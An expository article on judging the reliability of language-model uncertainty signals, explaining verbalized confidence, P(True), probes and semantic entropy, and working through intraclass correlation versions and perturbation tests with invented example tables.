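# Perturbation invariance and intraclass correlation as checks on the reliability of language-model uncertainty measurements

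## What a language model's uncertainty signal is and how it is judged

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its false answers can read as fluently as its true ones, so researchers look for a number, called an uncertainty signal, that indicates how far to trust an answer. When the signal suggests that an answer is unreliable, a system can decline to answer, check the answer elsewhere, or hand the question to a stronger model or a person. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) give all of these uses as reasons for wanting a signal. These uses require the signal to be reasonably stable, which researchers check in two main ways. They can reword the prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the signal stays the same,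 a property known as perturbation invariance. They can also compute the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between questions.

Suppose someone asks a model "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" and requests a confidence level with the answer. The model answers 1869, with 95% confidence. When the question is "The Suez Canal opened in what year?", it gives the same answer with 80% confidence, and when the request is "Tell me the year the Suez Canal opened", it does so with 65%. (The numbers are invented.) The fact in question is the same each time, and so is what the model learned about it in training. One could take the first score as the measurement, average the three, or conclude from the spread that there is no measurement. Each choice depends on a view about what the score is meant to measure and what counts as error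 in it.

### Where the number comes from

The review *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) groups uncertainty methods by the information they use: token probabilities, agreement among several outputs, internal states, or the model's own check of its answer.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as in the Suez example. The confidence it states, in words or numbers, is called verbalized confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, give "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples, and note that the method suits any model that produces language because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. A prompt can also request several candidate answers with a confidence for each, or the researcher can convert a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number afterwards.

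Token-probability confidence needs more access to the model, because it is calculated from the probability the model assigns to each token it might write next. Researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, usually by averaging their logarithms so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. These probabilities apply to strings of text rather than to claims. "1869", "It opened in 1869" and "November 1869" all give the same year for the canal's opening, but the probability is divided among them. Lin and colleagues point out that each way of phrasing a claim may therefore get a low probability even when the claim itself is in no doubt.

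One way to avoid this is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call this P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They distinguish it from P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

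Researchers usually compute P(IK) with a probe, a small classifier on top of the language model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at every token. A probe takes these as input and outputs a probability that the response is correct. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of such probes, treats that probability as the model's confidence. To train a probe, researchers need access to the model's hidden states and a set of answers labeled correct or incorrect.

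Semantic entropy goes back to the outputs but looks at many of them. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sets out three steps: sample several answers to the same prompt, group the ones that share a meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. If p(m) is the probability of meaning m, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) log p(m),

summed over the meanings. The probabilities can come from the model or, where those are hidden, from simple counts. Ten samples that all give 1869 in various phrasings have an entropy of zero. Seven for 1869 and three for 1859 give about 0.61 with natural logarithms, and an even split gives 0.69.

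Wang and Zhang distinguish an uncertainty score, which describes an input, from a confidence score, which describes an input together with one particular answer. Semantic entropy and P(IK) are scores for the question, while verbalized confidence, token-probability confidence and P(True) are normally scores for the answer. The difference matters when a prompt is reworded, because the rewording can change the answer. If the third prompt had produced the answer 1859, lower confidence in that answer would not have been a fault in the signal.

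### Properties that the word "reliable" runs together

In ordinary speech, a reliable signal is one that can be trusted, but this mixes up several properties. If a 70 kg person steps on a bathroom scale three times and it reads 72 kg each time, the scale is repeatable but wrong. If it adds 2 kg to everyone's weight, it still ranks the members of a household correctly. If it is stuck at 72 kg, it is perfectly repeatable, but its readings carry no information about anyone's weight.

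An uncertainty signal is repeatable if it gives the same score for the same prompt with the same settings. It is stable across wordings if it gives the same score, within some tolerance, for different prompts that ask the same thing. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) treats stability across wordings as a separate requirement and calls it robustness. It uses "stability" to mean the consistency of confidence across answers that mean the same thing, which can confuse readers comparing papers. A researcher can test both repeatability and stability across wordings without knowing any correct answers. That is much of their appeal, because the questions on which people most want a confidence level include forecasts and open problems, which have no answer key.

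Calibration and discrimination do need the key. A signal is calibrated if its values match observed rates of success: for every value q,

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q,

so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence turn out right. In practice researchers sort the scores into bins and average the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, which gives the expected calibration error. Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

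A signal can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and vice versa. A model that gets 65% of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 65% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose another model is right half the time and gives every correct answer a score of 0.6 and every incorrect one a score of 0.5. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.45, because the answers at 0.6 are always right and the answers at 0.5 are always wrong. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as indifferent to calibration for this reason, and they also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which is sensitive to both properties. The model with the constant 65% would also pass any test of repeatability or rewording.

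Validity, the hardest of these properties to define, is the degree to which a score measures what someone claims it measures. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) cites a strict definition: the attribute must exist in the system, and changes in it must cause changes in the score. He also follows the modern view in testing that validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the instrument alone.

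Semantic entropy supports that view. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed their version to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training data and gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero. That correctly measures how widely the model's answers spread over meanings, but it badly understates the risk of error. Farquhar and colleagues use the score to predict incorrect answers, since many of those are confabulations, but they say explicitly that it does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

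Calibration and discrimination are evidence for validity, but they compare a score with correctness, and something other than uncertainty can predict correctness. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote about P(IK) that the classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of probes, controls for difficulty by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Stated confidence, by contrast, may reflect a style of communication acquired in training, as Wang and Zhang warn. Lin and colleagues observe that a model could in principle be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs.

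### Observed score, stable score and error

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to deal with exam marks and the like, offers a simple way to describe the Suez scores. It writes each observed score as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E,

where T is a stable score and E is error. To use this one has to decide what is being measured and what merely varies along the way. Here the thing measured is the question, or more exactly the model's uncertainty about that question. Prompts and runs are the conditions of measurement. For question q under condition c, the model becomes

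X(q, c) = T(q) + E(q, c).

Much of the writing on AI evaluation makes a different choice about what is being measured and what counts as error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, is about ranking models on a benchmark, so it measures the model and treats differences in difficulty between questions as error. When the subject is one model's uncertainty, the signal should pick up those differences. The same table of numbers can therefore yield two quite different reliabilities, and a reliability value is close to meaningless without a statement of what was measured.

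If the Suez wordings were the only conditions of interest, and the model always returned the same score for each, T would be the mean of the three scores, 80, and the errors would be +15, 0 and −15. This is how the theory defines T in general: it is the expected score over the conditions of measurement. The error averages to zero for every question simply because of that definition, and it follows that the variances add across a set of questions:

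Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E).

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from their stable part, Var(T) / Var(X). If the stable scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, so the reliability is 400 / 500 = 0.8. The intraclass correlation estimates this share from data.

T is traditionally called the "true score", which is misleading. It is the average that an infinite number of readings under those conditions would give, and it may differ from both the model's true uncertainty and the confidence that the evidence warrants. It also depends on which conditions are included. If a fourth wording is added and the model answers 40% to it, the stable score for the Suez question drops from 80 to 70, even though the model hasn't changed.

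The stable score can be split further into T(q) = u(q) + b(q), where u is the uncertainty we want to measure and b is anything else that persists across conditions. If training has made the model overstate its confidence by 15 points on every question, b is constant, so it has no variance and doesn't affect the reliability. If b differs between questions, for example because the model states higher confidence on long questions, it adds variance to the stable part and may well increase the reliability. Averaging over more prompts removes E but doesn't change b. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly points out that a language model grading other models' answers can be perfectly reliable but invalid if it consistently favors whichever answer comes first.

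Low reliability limits validity, because measurement error limits how well a score can track anything. The observed correlation between a score and a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Lin gives the example of a reliability of 0.40, for which the maximum correlation is about 0.63 even if the criterion is measured perfectly. Lin also repeats the maxim that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. This is not strictly true of the coefficients, since 0.63 is larger than 0.40.

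### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Psychologists estimate reliability in several ways, and two of them carry over directly. Test–retest reliability comes from giving the same people the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability comes from giving them two versions of the test that are meant to be equivalent. Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, translates the first into independent runs of the same prompt with the same parameters, and the second into prompts with the same meaning and different wording. He is writing about personality inventories and similar tests applied to models, but nothing in the translation depends on that. For an uncertainty signal, one collects a score for every question in a first run and again in a second, and correlates the two columns across questions. For parallel forms the columns are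 two wordings. (A plain correlation ignores a wording that lowers every score by the same amount. Whether to count such a shift as error is a choice that the intraclass correlation makes explicit.)

A signal can be stable across repeated runs and still change with the wording of the prompt. Suppose the first Suez prompt returns 95% on every run, the second always 80% and the third always 65%, and other questions behave similarly, though the wording that scores highest varies from question to question. Test–retest reliability is then perfect for each prompt, because the effect of the wording is part of the stable score. When the wording varies as well, the same effect counts as error.

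A common shortcut is to set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to zero, so that the model takes the most probable token. Lin expects near-perfect test–retest consistency at this setting but cautions that it may be the least representative of ordinary use. In the workflow paper, Lin adds that rounding in the arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model can still cause some variation. The runs also have to be independent. Each needs a fresh session, because an earlier reply left in the conversation would influence the next one. Any software that stores and reuses replies must be off, because it would make the model look perfectly repeatable by returning the same stored reply. Neither a temperature of zero nor independent runs address the error due to wording.

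What a repeated run can change depends on the signal.

| Signal | What can differ between two runs of the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The sampled answer, and the confidence level stated with it |
| Token-probability confidence | The sampled answer; for a fixed answer, only numerical noise |
| P(True) | The proposed answer, if the model samples a new one |
| Probe on internal states | Numerical noise if the probe sees only the question; otherwise also the sampled answer |
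| Semantic entropy | The set of sampled answers, and how they fall into groups |

Unlike the other signals here, semantic entropy measures variation between answers, so the difference between a reply of 1869 on one run and 1859 on the next is not itself measurement error. Measurement error is the difference between the entropy calculated from one batch of ten samples and the entropy calculated from another. A test–retest study of semantic entropy therefore has to repeat the whole batch.

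Using parallel forms also assumes that the forms are equivalent, which repeated runs do not require. "In what year did work on the Suez Canal end?" is about a different event, even though it looks like another version of the same question. The date of that event is easier to dispute, so a model that became less sure on reading the question might be responding correctly.

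## How the intraclass correlation is computed and what changes its value

Suppose a researcher puts four questions to a model under three prompts, A, B and C, which ask for the same thing in different words, and writes down the confidence the model states each time. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 92 | 78 | 70 | 80 |
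| Q2 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 70 |
| Q3 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Q4 | 58 | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| Mean | 75 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

The four questions have the same order of confidence under every prompt, but the model is on average 10 points more confident under A than under B, and 10 points more under B than under C. This signal might be excellent for ranking the questions but poor for decisions that depend on the number itself. The intraclass correlation (ICC) has a version for each use, and on this table the versions range from 0.56 to 0.99.

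The usual formulas come from research on human judges. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) considered k judges who each rate n targets. Here the targets are questions and the judges are prompts, so n = 4 and k = 3.

### From scores to variances

Analysis of variance splits every score in the table into four parts:

score = overall mean + question effect + prompt effect + residual.

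A question's effect is its mean minus the overall mean of 65, which gives +15 for Q1. A prompt's effect is calculated in the same way and is +10 for A. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives an expected confidence of 65 + 15 + 10 = 90 for Q1 under prompt A. The model's stated confidence was 92, so the residual is 2. Every other residual in the table is 2, −2 or 0.

The residual includes both the interaction between prompt and question, since a prompt may suit one question better than another, and any variation between runs, since the model may give a different number when it runs the same prompt again. Separating the two requires more than one run in each cell.

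The next step is to turn each set of effects into a mean square, which is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom:

MSQ (questions) = k × Σ(question effect)² / (n − 1) = 3 × 500 / 3 = 500

MSP (prompts) = n × Σ(prompt effect)² / (k − 1) = 4 × 200 / 2 = 400

MSE (residual) = Σ(residual)² / [(n − 1)(k − 1)] = 32 / 6 = 5.33

A mean square is not yet the variance we want. Each question's mean is an average over k scores, so it still contains some residual noise, and the question means vary more than the stable scores do. Their variance is that of the stable scores plus 1/k of the residual variance. Multiplying by k shows that MSQ estimates k × (question variance) + (residual variance). The prompt effects don't appear in it, because every question received the same three prompts and the shifts are the same for all of them. In the same way, MSP estimates n × (prompt variance) + (residual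 variance), and MSE estimates the residual variance alone. Solving for the three variances gives:

question variance = (500 − 5.33) / 3 = 164.9

prompt variance = (400 − 5.33) / 4 = 98.7

residual variance = 5.3

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive these relations in full and obtain the single-score versions of the ICC from them. All versions have the question variance in the numerator but differ in which variance counts as error in the denominator.

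If a shift between prompts counts as error, the ICC is 164.9 / (164.9 + 98.7 + 5.3) = 0.61, which is the agreement version, ICC(2,1). If a shift is harmless, the prompt variance (98.7) drops out and the ICC is 164.9 / (164.9 + 5.3) = 0.97, which is the consistency version, ICC(3,1). Most software and papers write both formulas in terms of mean squares.

| Version | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
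| ICC(1,1) | (MSQ − MSW) / [MSQ + (k − 1)MSW] | 0.56 |
| ICC(2,1) | (MSQ − MSE) / [MSQ + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSP − MSE)/n] | 0.61 |
| ICC(3,1) | (MSQ − MSE) / [MSQ + (k − 1)MSE] | 0.97 |
| ICC(1,k) | (MSQ − MSW) / MSQ | 0.79 |
| ICC(2,k) | (MSQ − MSE) / [MSQ + (MSP − MSE)/n] | 0.83 |
| ICC(3,k) | (MSQ − MSE) / MSQ | 0.99 |

In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, the first number in brackets gives the study design and the second gives the number of scores in each reading. MSW, the mean square within questions, pools the prompt effects with the residuals, so it equals (800 + 32) / 8 = 104.

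McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, brought the number of versions to ten. They use the letters A and C for agreement and consistency, so their ICC(A,1) is ICC(2,1) and their ICC(C,1) is ICC(3,1). A comparison of the two systems by Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, makes clear that several of the ten share a formula, so there are still only six different calculations. (Anyone who copies the formulas from that guideline should know that its entry for ICC(1,1) has k + 1 where k − 1 belongs. On the table above the misprint would turn 0.56 into 0.43.)

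### Choosing a version

ICC(1,1) is for studies in which each question has its own prompts, drawn at random. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* has this kind of design. Its patients returned for repeat sessions on their own schedules, so one patient's second session did not correspond to another's. Similarly, when a researcher has a second model paraphrase each question separately, the first paraphrase of the Suez question does not correspond to the first paraphrase of a chemistry question. They share only the label "paraphrase 1", so it makes no sense to compute an average effect for it.

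If the three prompts are instead three ways of asking for a confidence level, and the researcher uses each of them with every question, then each column holds the results for one wording and a two-way version is right. Using ICC(1,1) on such a table gives a value that is too low. The formula subtracts 104, which includes the prompt shifts, from MSQ, but those shifts cancel in the differences between question means because every question gets the same three prompts. The subtraction leaves a question variance of (500 − 104) / 3 = 132 instead of 164.9, and an ICC of 132 / (132 + 104) = 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the one-way formula when such shifts are more than negligible, because it then estimates neither agreement nor consistency.

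The choice between agreement and consistency has the largest effect on the values in this table, and the right choice depends on how the score will be used. Suppose a system passes on answers with at least 65% confidence and sends the rest to a person. It passes on three of the four answers under prompt A, two under B, and one under C. The system's behavior depends heavily on the wording, and the agreement value of 0.61 reflects this. But if the system always sends the least confident quarter of answers to a person, it picks Q4 under every prompt, and the consistency value of 0.97 is more relevant.

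Koo and Li describe consistency as the degree to which one rater's score equals another's plus a constant, so a prompt that compresses the scale counts as inconsistent. If one prompt gives 80, 70, 60 and 50 and another gives 40, 35, 30 and 25, the ordinary correlation between them is 1, but ICC(3,1) is 0.8.

Statisticians disagreed about whether consistency counts as reliability. Shrout and Fleiss report that Bartko wanted to limit reliability to agreement and that Algina objected. They side with Algina, and their counterexample seems to me hard to answer on its own terms. If a single judge rates every target and the ratings are then used in a correlation, the judge's general severity has no effect on the result.

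 The same holds for a model that answers every question under one prompt.

Choosing an ICC also raises the question of whether the prompts in the study are the only ones of interest. Shrout and Fleiss tied ICC(3,1) to "fixed" judges, who are the only judges of interest, and ICC(2,1) to judges who are a random sample of possible judges. Many later guides repeat the pairing. McGraw and Wong separated this question from the choice between agreement and consistency, since either can be measured with fixed or random judges. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. The raters in a study are rarely all the raters there could be, and if they were, it is unclear what the coefficient would generalize to. The same reasoning applies to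 prompts, since a researcher who writes three paraphrases almost always wants to know about paraphrases in general. But three paraphrases by one author are a convenience sample, and ten Hove and colleagues warn that such samples may not support a generalization to the wider population.

When it is unclear how people will use the scores, it is sensible to report both the agreement and consistency values, as Liljequist and colleagues recommend. Any gap between the two is due to the prompt shifts. Liljequist and colleagues also suggest an F-test for those shifts, MSP / MSE, which is 75 here and would be around 1 if there were no shifts. In Shrout and Fleiss's own example, with four judges and six targets, the agreement value is 0.29 and the consistency value is 0.71. The values differ because the judges' average scores range from 2.5 to 7.67, as the ratings reprinted in AgreeStat's *Intraclass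 Correlation* show.

### Averaging over several prompts

A system can also ask under several prompts and use the mean. Averaging over m prompts leaves the question variance alone and divides the prompt and residual variances by m, provided the prompts are independent draws from the same population. If r is the ICC of a single score, the reliability of the mean is

r(m) = m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r].

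This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For the agreement version with three prompts, it gives 3 × 0.613 / (1 + 2 × 0.613) = 0.83, which is the ICC(2,3) in the table of formulas. It also raises ICC(3,1) from 0.97 to 0.99. Shrout and Fleiss note that ICC(3,k) equals Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient familiar from questionnaires. They also note that, with fixed judges, ICC(3,k) requires assuming that judges and targets don't interact.

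Averaging can raise the ICC greatly when single scores are unreliable. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of how strongly various properties apply to a word with ratings from language models. For words without a context, the ICC was 0.40 for one person's rating and 0.84 for the mean of eight people's ratings, as the formula predicts.

An averaged ICC describes only the reliability of the average. Shrout and Fleiss discuss a study of interpersonal warmth whose author correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean of 30 observers, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to test a signal with 30 prompts, publish the averaged ICC, and deploy the model with one prompt. Averaging over enough raters gives almost any signal a high ICC. In *Measuring how motivation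 affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.31 and an ICC(3,k) of 0.99.

One can also turn the formula around to find how many prompts a target reliability R requires:

m = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)].

Raising the reliability from 0.61 to 0.90 takes 5.7 prompts, so six in practice. Shrout and Fleiss more cautiously use the lower end of the confidence interval in place of r. With four questions and three prompts, that lower end is about 0.04, which raises the requirement to well over 200 prompts. A table of this size is therefore too small to determine how many prompts to use.

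### The spread of the questions

The next example uses different questions, with means of 68, 66, 64 and 62 instead of 80, 70, 60 and 50, but the same prompt effects and residuals as the first table.

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 80 | 66 | 58 | 68 |
| Q2 | 74 | 68 | 56 | 66 |
| Q3 | 76 | 64 | 52 | 64 |
| Q4 | 70 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
| Mean | 75 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

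MSP and MSE are still 400 and 5.33, but MSQ has dropped from 500 to 20. ICC(3,1) is now 0.48 and ICC(2,1) is 0.04. Rewording changes the scores exactly as much as before, but both ICCs are lower because the model's confidence is nearly the same across these four questions.

With the prompt and residual variances of these tables, the spread of the questions alone can produce nearly any value:

| Standard deviation of stable question scores | ICC(3,1) | ICC(2,1) |
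|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (second table) | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 12.8 (first table) | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An ICC therefore describes a signal on a particular set of questions. A model's verbalized confidence does not have a single reliability of, say, 0.61, and an ICC of 0.61 on school trivia and 0.40 on medical questions does not show that the signal is noisier on the medical questions. A researcher can also raise the ICC, deliberately or not, by adding some very easy questions and some impossible ones.

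This dependence is reasonable when the purpose is to tell questions apart, because a disturbance of 10 points is worse when the questions differ by 2 points than when they differ by 30. But an ICC from a broad set of questions can be misleading when applied to a narrow one. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar problem with benchmarks: the overall reliability can be high while the benchmark hardly separates the strongest models, because nearly all the items are too easy for them. Similarly, a confidence score might have an excellent ICC on a mixed set of questions and still be useless for ranking the hard ones.

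It also helps to report the size of the error in the units of the score. The standard error of measurement, which is the square root of the error variance, is √(98.7 + 5.3) = 10.2 points for agreement and √5.3 = 2.3 points for consistency. These values are the same for both tables, and they indicate how far a score is likely to move if someone rewords the prompt.

### Constant scores and negative values

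In the extreme case, a model states 95% for every question under every prompt. All the mean squares are then zero, so each formula gives 0/0. The ICC is undefined because there are no differences between questions whose reliability could be estimated. Koo and Li remark that identical sets of ratings give an ICC of 1, but this is true only if the ratings differ between targets.

If the model instead states 95% for everything under A, 80% under B and 65% under C, the result depends on the version of the ICC. Consistency is still 0/0, agreement is 0, and ICC(1,1) is −0.5. If the model nearly always states 95% but occasionally states 90%, without any pattern, the ICC will be close to zero even though the scores hardly change. Real models' stated confidence often clusters near the top of the scale, so researchers should check the raw scores before attributing a low ICC to the wording.

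An ICC estimate can be negative, even though a share of variance can't be, because the formulas estimate the question variance by subtraction. In the second table, the one-way estimate of that variance is (20 − 104) / 3 = −28, which makes ICC(1,1) −0.37 and ICC(1,3) −4.2. Liljequist and colleagues explain a negative ICC(1,1) as an unlucky estimate of a true value that is zero or above, most likely in small samples. That explanation is reasonable when the one-way design is right, but the values in the second table are negative because the one-way formula was wrongly applied to data with large prompt shifts.

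Other negative values reflect real disagreement between prompts. If one prompt gives 80, 70, 60 and 50 for four questions and a second gives 50, 60, 70 and 80, ICC(3,1) is −1 because the second prompt has reversed the order of the questions. Replacing −1 with zero would hide this reversal.

### Confidence intervals and verbal labels

Any ICC computed from a finite table is an estimate, and the interval around it is often very wide. For the first table, the 95% interval is 0.81 to just under 1 for ICC(3,1) and about 0.04 to 0.96 for ICC(2,1).

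The agreement interval is so much wider because it also depends on the prompt variance, which three prompts estimate poorly. Fleiss and Shrout therefore base the interval on all three mean squares in *Approximate Interval Estimation for a Certain Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*. Adding questions cannot remove this uncertainty. Even if the researcher had asked an unlimited number of questions under A, B and C, and so knew the question variance, the residual variance and the three prompt effects exactly, the estimate of the variance of prompt effects in the wider population would still rest on three values. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their variance extends from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate, and ICC(2,1) could lie anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.84. With ten prompts and the same estimates, the range for ICC(2,1) would be roughly 0.33 to 0.76.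 A researcher interested in agreement would therefore benefit from using more prompts, even if that meant asking fewer questions.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty to the ICC estimate. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) studied this for language models that grade text, using a small number of human labels to estimate the models' reliability against human graders. Using a matching procedure instead of random sampling to choose which texts to label reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% across several coefficients, including the ICC.

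Researchers often describe an ICC with a word, most commonly from Koo and Li's scale: below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. Koo and Li are more cautious about these labels than many who cite them. They write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, that a low ICC may reflect a lack of variety among the subjects, and that their labels assume at least 30 varied subjects and three raters where possible. They also apply the labels to the confidence interval, not the estimate. By that rule, the agreement in the first table is "poor to excellent", because twelve scores are too few to estimate the ICC precisely.

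Other scales use different boundaries. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* follows the statistician Rosner, who rates values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as excellent. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* uses boundaries of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, which it wrongly attributes to Koo and Li. A value of 0.61 can therefore be "moderate", "fair or good" or "good", depending on which scale is cited.

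A more serious problem with the labels is that they describe a number whose meaning depends on the ICC version and the questions. In the first table, consistency is "excellent" and agreement is "moderate", but with a narrower set of questions both become "poor", even though the prompts affect the model in the same way. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use, which seems right. More error is acceptable in a score used to choose which answers a person checks first than in one used to decide whether anyone checks at all.

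Readers need to know at least which version of the ICC the researchers used, but studies often omit this. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that none of the studies that correctly used an ICC stated the version. *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* reserves its top rating for studies that describe the model or formula and match it to the design. When the ICC is computed across prompts, readers would also want to know the number and source of the prompts, the spread of the question scores and the interval around the ICC.

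### Why reliability limits validity but does not establish it

The limit that Lin gives, a correlation of at most 0.63 for a reliability of 0.40, follows from the definition of reliability in a few steps. With X = T + E as before, let Y be some criterion, such as how often the model answers each question correctly over many attempts. If the error is unrelated to the criterion, only T contributes to the covariance of X with Y, so

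corr(X, Y) = Cov(T, Y) / [SD(X) × SD(Y)] = corr(T, Y) × SD(T) / SD(X).

The last factor is the square root of the reliability, because reliability is Var(T) / Var(X). No correlation can be greater than 1, so corr(X, Y) cannot exceed √reliability, which is about 0.63 when the reliability is 0.40. If the criterion also contains measurement error, the limit is lower.

Kolling and colleagues compare language models against this limit. Their averaged human ratings had a reliability of 0.84, so even a perfect model could be expected to correlate with them at only √0.84 = 0.92. The language models reached a correlation of 0.73, or 80% of that limit.

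The reliability in the formula has to match how the scores are used in the correlation. If all the questions use the same prompt, a general shift in confidence doesn't affect the correlation, so the consistency value applies and the limit for the first table is √0.97 = 0.98. If each question gets a randomly chosen prompt, the shifts add noise and the limit is √0.61 = 0.78.

The derivation also assumed that error is unrelated to the criterion, which can fail for uncertainty signals. Suppose Y records whether the answer to a particular prompt was correct. A clumsy rewording might lead the model to a wrong answer and also lower its confidence. The ICC counts that drop as error, even though it is useful information about the answer. In the extreme case, all questions could have the same stable score while confidence rises and falls with correctness from one prompt to the next, so that reliability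 is 0 and the correlation with correctness is 1. The limit holds when the criterion is a fixed property of the question, but it may not hold when the criterion changes with the answer.

Even where it holds, it is only an upper limit. The ICC does not detect anything that affects all prompts alike. Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every score leaves every version of the ICC unchanged. Replacing each score with 100 minus that score also leaves the ICC unchanged, even though the signal then points the wrong way.

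This example shows how much an error can raise the ICC when it differs between questions but is the same for all prompts. Suppose the evidence warrants confidence levels of 62, 64, 66 and 68 for Q1 to Q4. Suppose also that question length biases the model's scores, adding 18 points for Q1 and 6 for Q2, which are long, and subtracting 6 for Q3 and 18 for Q4, which are short. The model's stable scores are then 80, 70, 60 and 50. Adding the usual prompt effects and residuals gives exactly the numbers in the first table.

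Without the bias, ICC(3,1) would have been 0.48 and ICC(2,1) 0.04, because the warranted levels are as close together as the means in the second table. The bias raises the coefficients to 0.97 and 0.61, even though it reverses the correct order of the questions. The formula cannot separate variance caused by the bias from variance in the warranted levels, because both repeat under every prompt.

Lin describes a similar effect in personality questionnaires for language models. Training that makes a model agreeable can push its answers to many items in the same direction, which artificially raises alpha, a coefficient identical to ICC(3,k).

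## How a perturbation test is built

A perturbation test measures how much a model's confidence score changes across prompts that should produce the same confidence. Unlike the ICC, it doesn't compare this change with the spread of scores across questions. To pass, the change must stay within a limit chosen beforehand. The researcher also has to compare it with the change that occurs when the same prompt is run again. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when the researcher chooses the prompts.

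### Which part of the prompt to change

A prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence level has several parts, and each can affect the score in its own way.

| Change | Example | Why the score might move |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "The Suez Canal opened in what year?" | The model reads the question differently or answers it differently |
| Answer instruction | A request for a short answer | The answers change in length and form |
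| Confidence question | "How likely is it that you are right?" instead of "How sure are you?" | The model states its confidence differently |
| Response scale | 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100 | Rounding, or a habit of using certain numbers |
| Order of the evidence | Two passages change places | The model gives more weight to one position |
| Irrelevant text | A remark about the weather in Port Said | Distraction |

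All six changes can affect verbalized confidence, but rewording the confidence question can affect semantic entropy only if the sampling prompt includes that question. Changing one part at a time is best, because a researcher who changes several at once cannot tell which change moved the score.

Rounding alone can change a score. A model that states 84 on a scale of 0 to 100 has to choose 8 on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and 8 converts back to 80. Other changes to the prompt preserve its meaning only under certain conditions. Two independent newspaper reports can be swapped safely, but swapping two undated log entries changes the meaning if the later one corrects the earlier one. Text added as irrelevant must have no bearing on the answer, which rules out a remark about how often people misdate the canal.

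Seemingly harmless changes to the answer instruction can have large effects. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested, among other things, whether uncertainty signals for models that answer questions about images show more uncertainty for poor photographs than for clear ones. For P(True) on the open model Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC was 0.29, so the model tended to be more confident about the poor photographs. Adding "Answer with a short phrase." after the question raised the AUROC to 0.79. When the instruction came before the question instead, the AUROC was 0.25. The request for a short phrase also made the four models in this test refuse less often when the photograph was poor, so P(True) was often measured on a different kind of answer.

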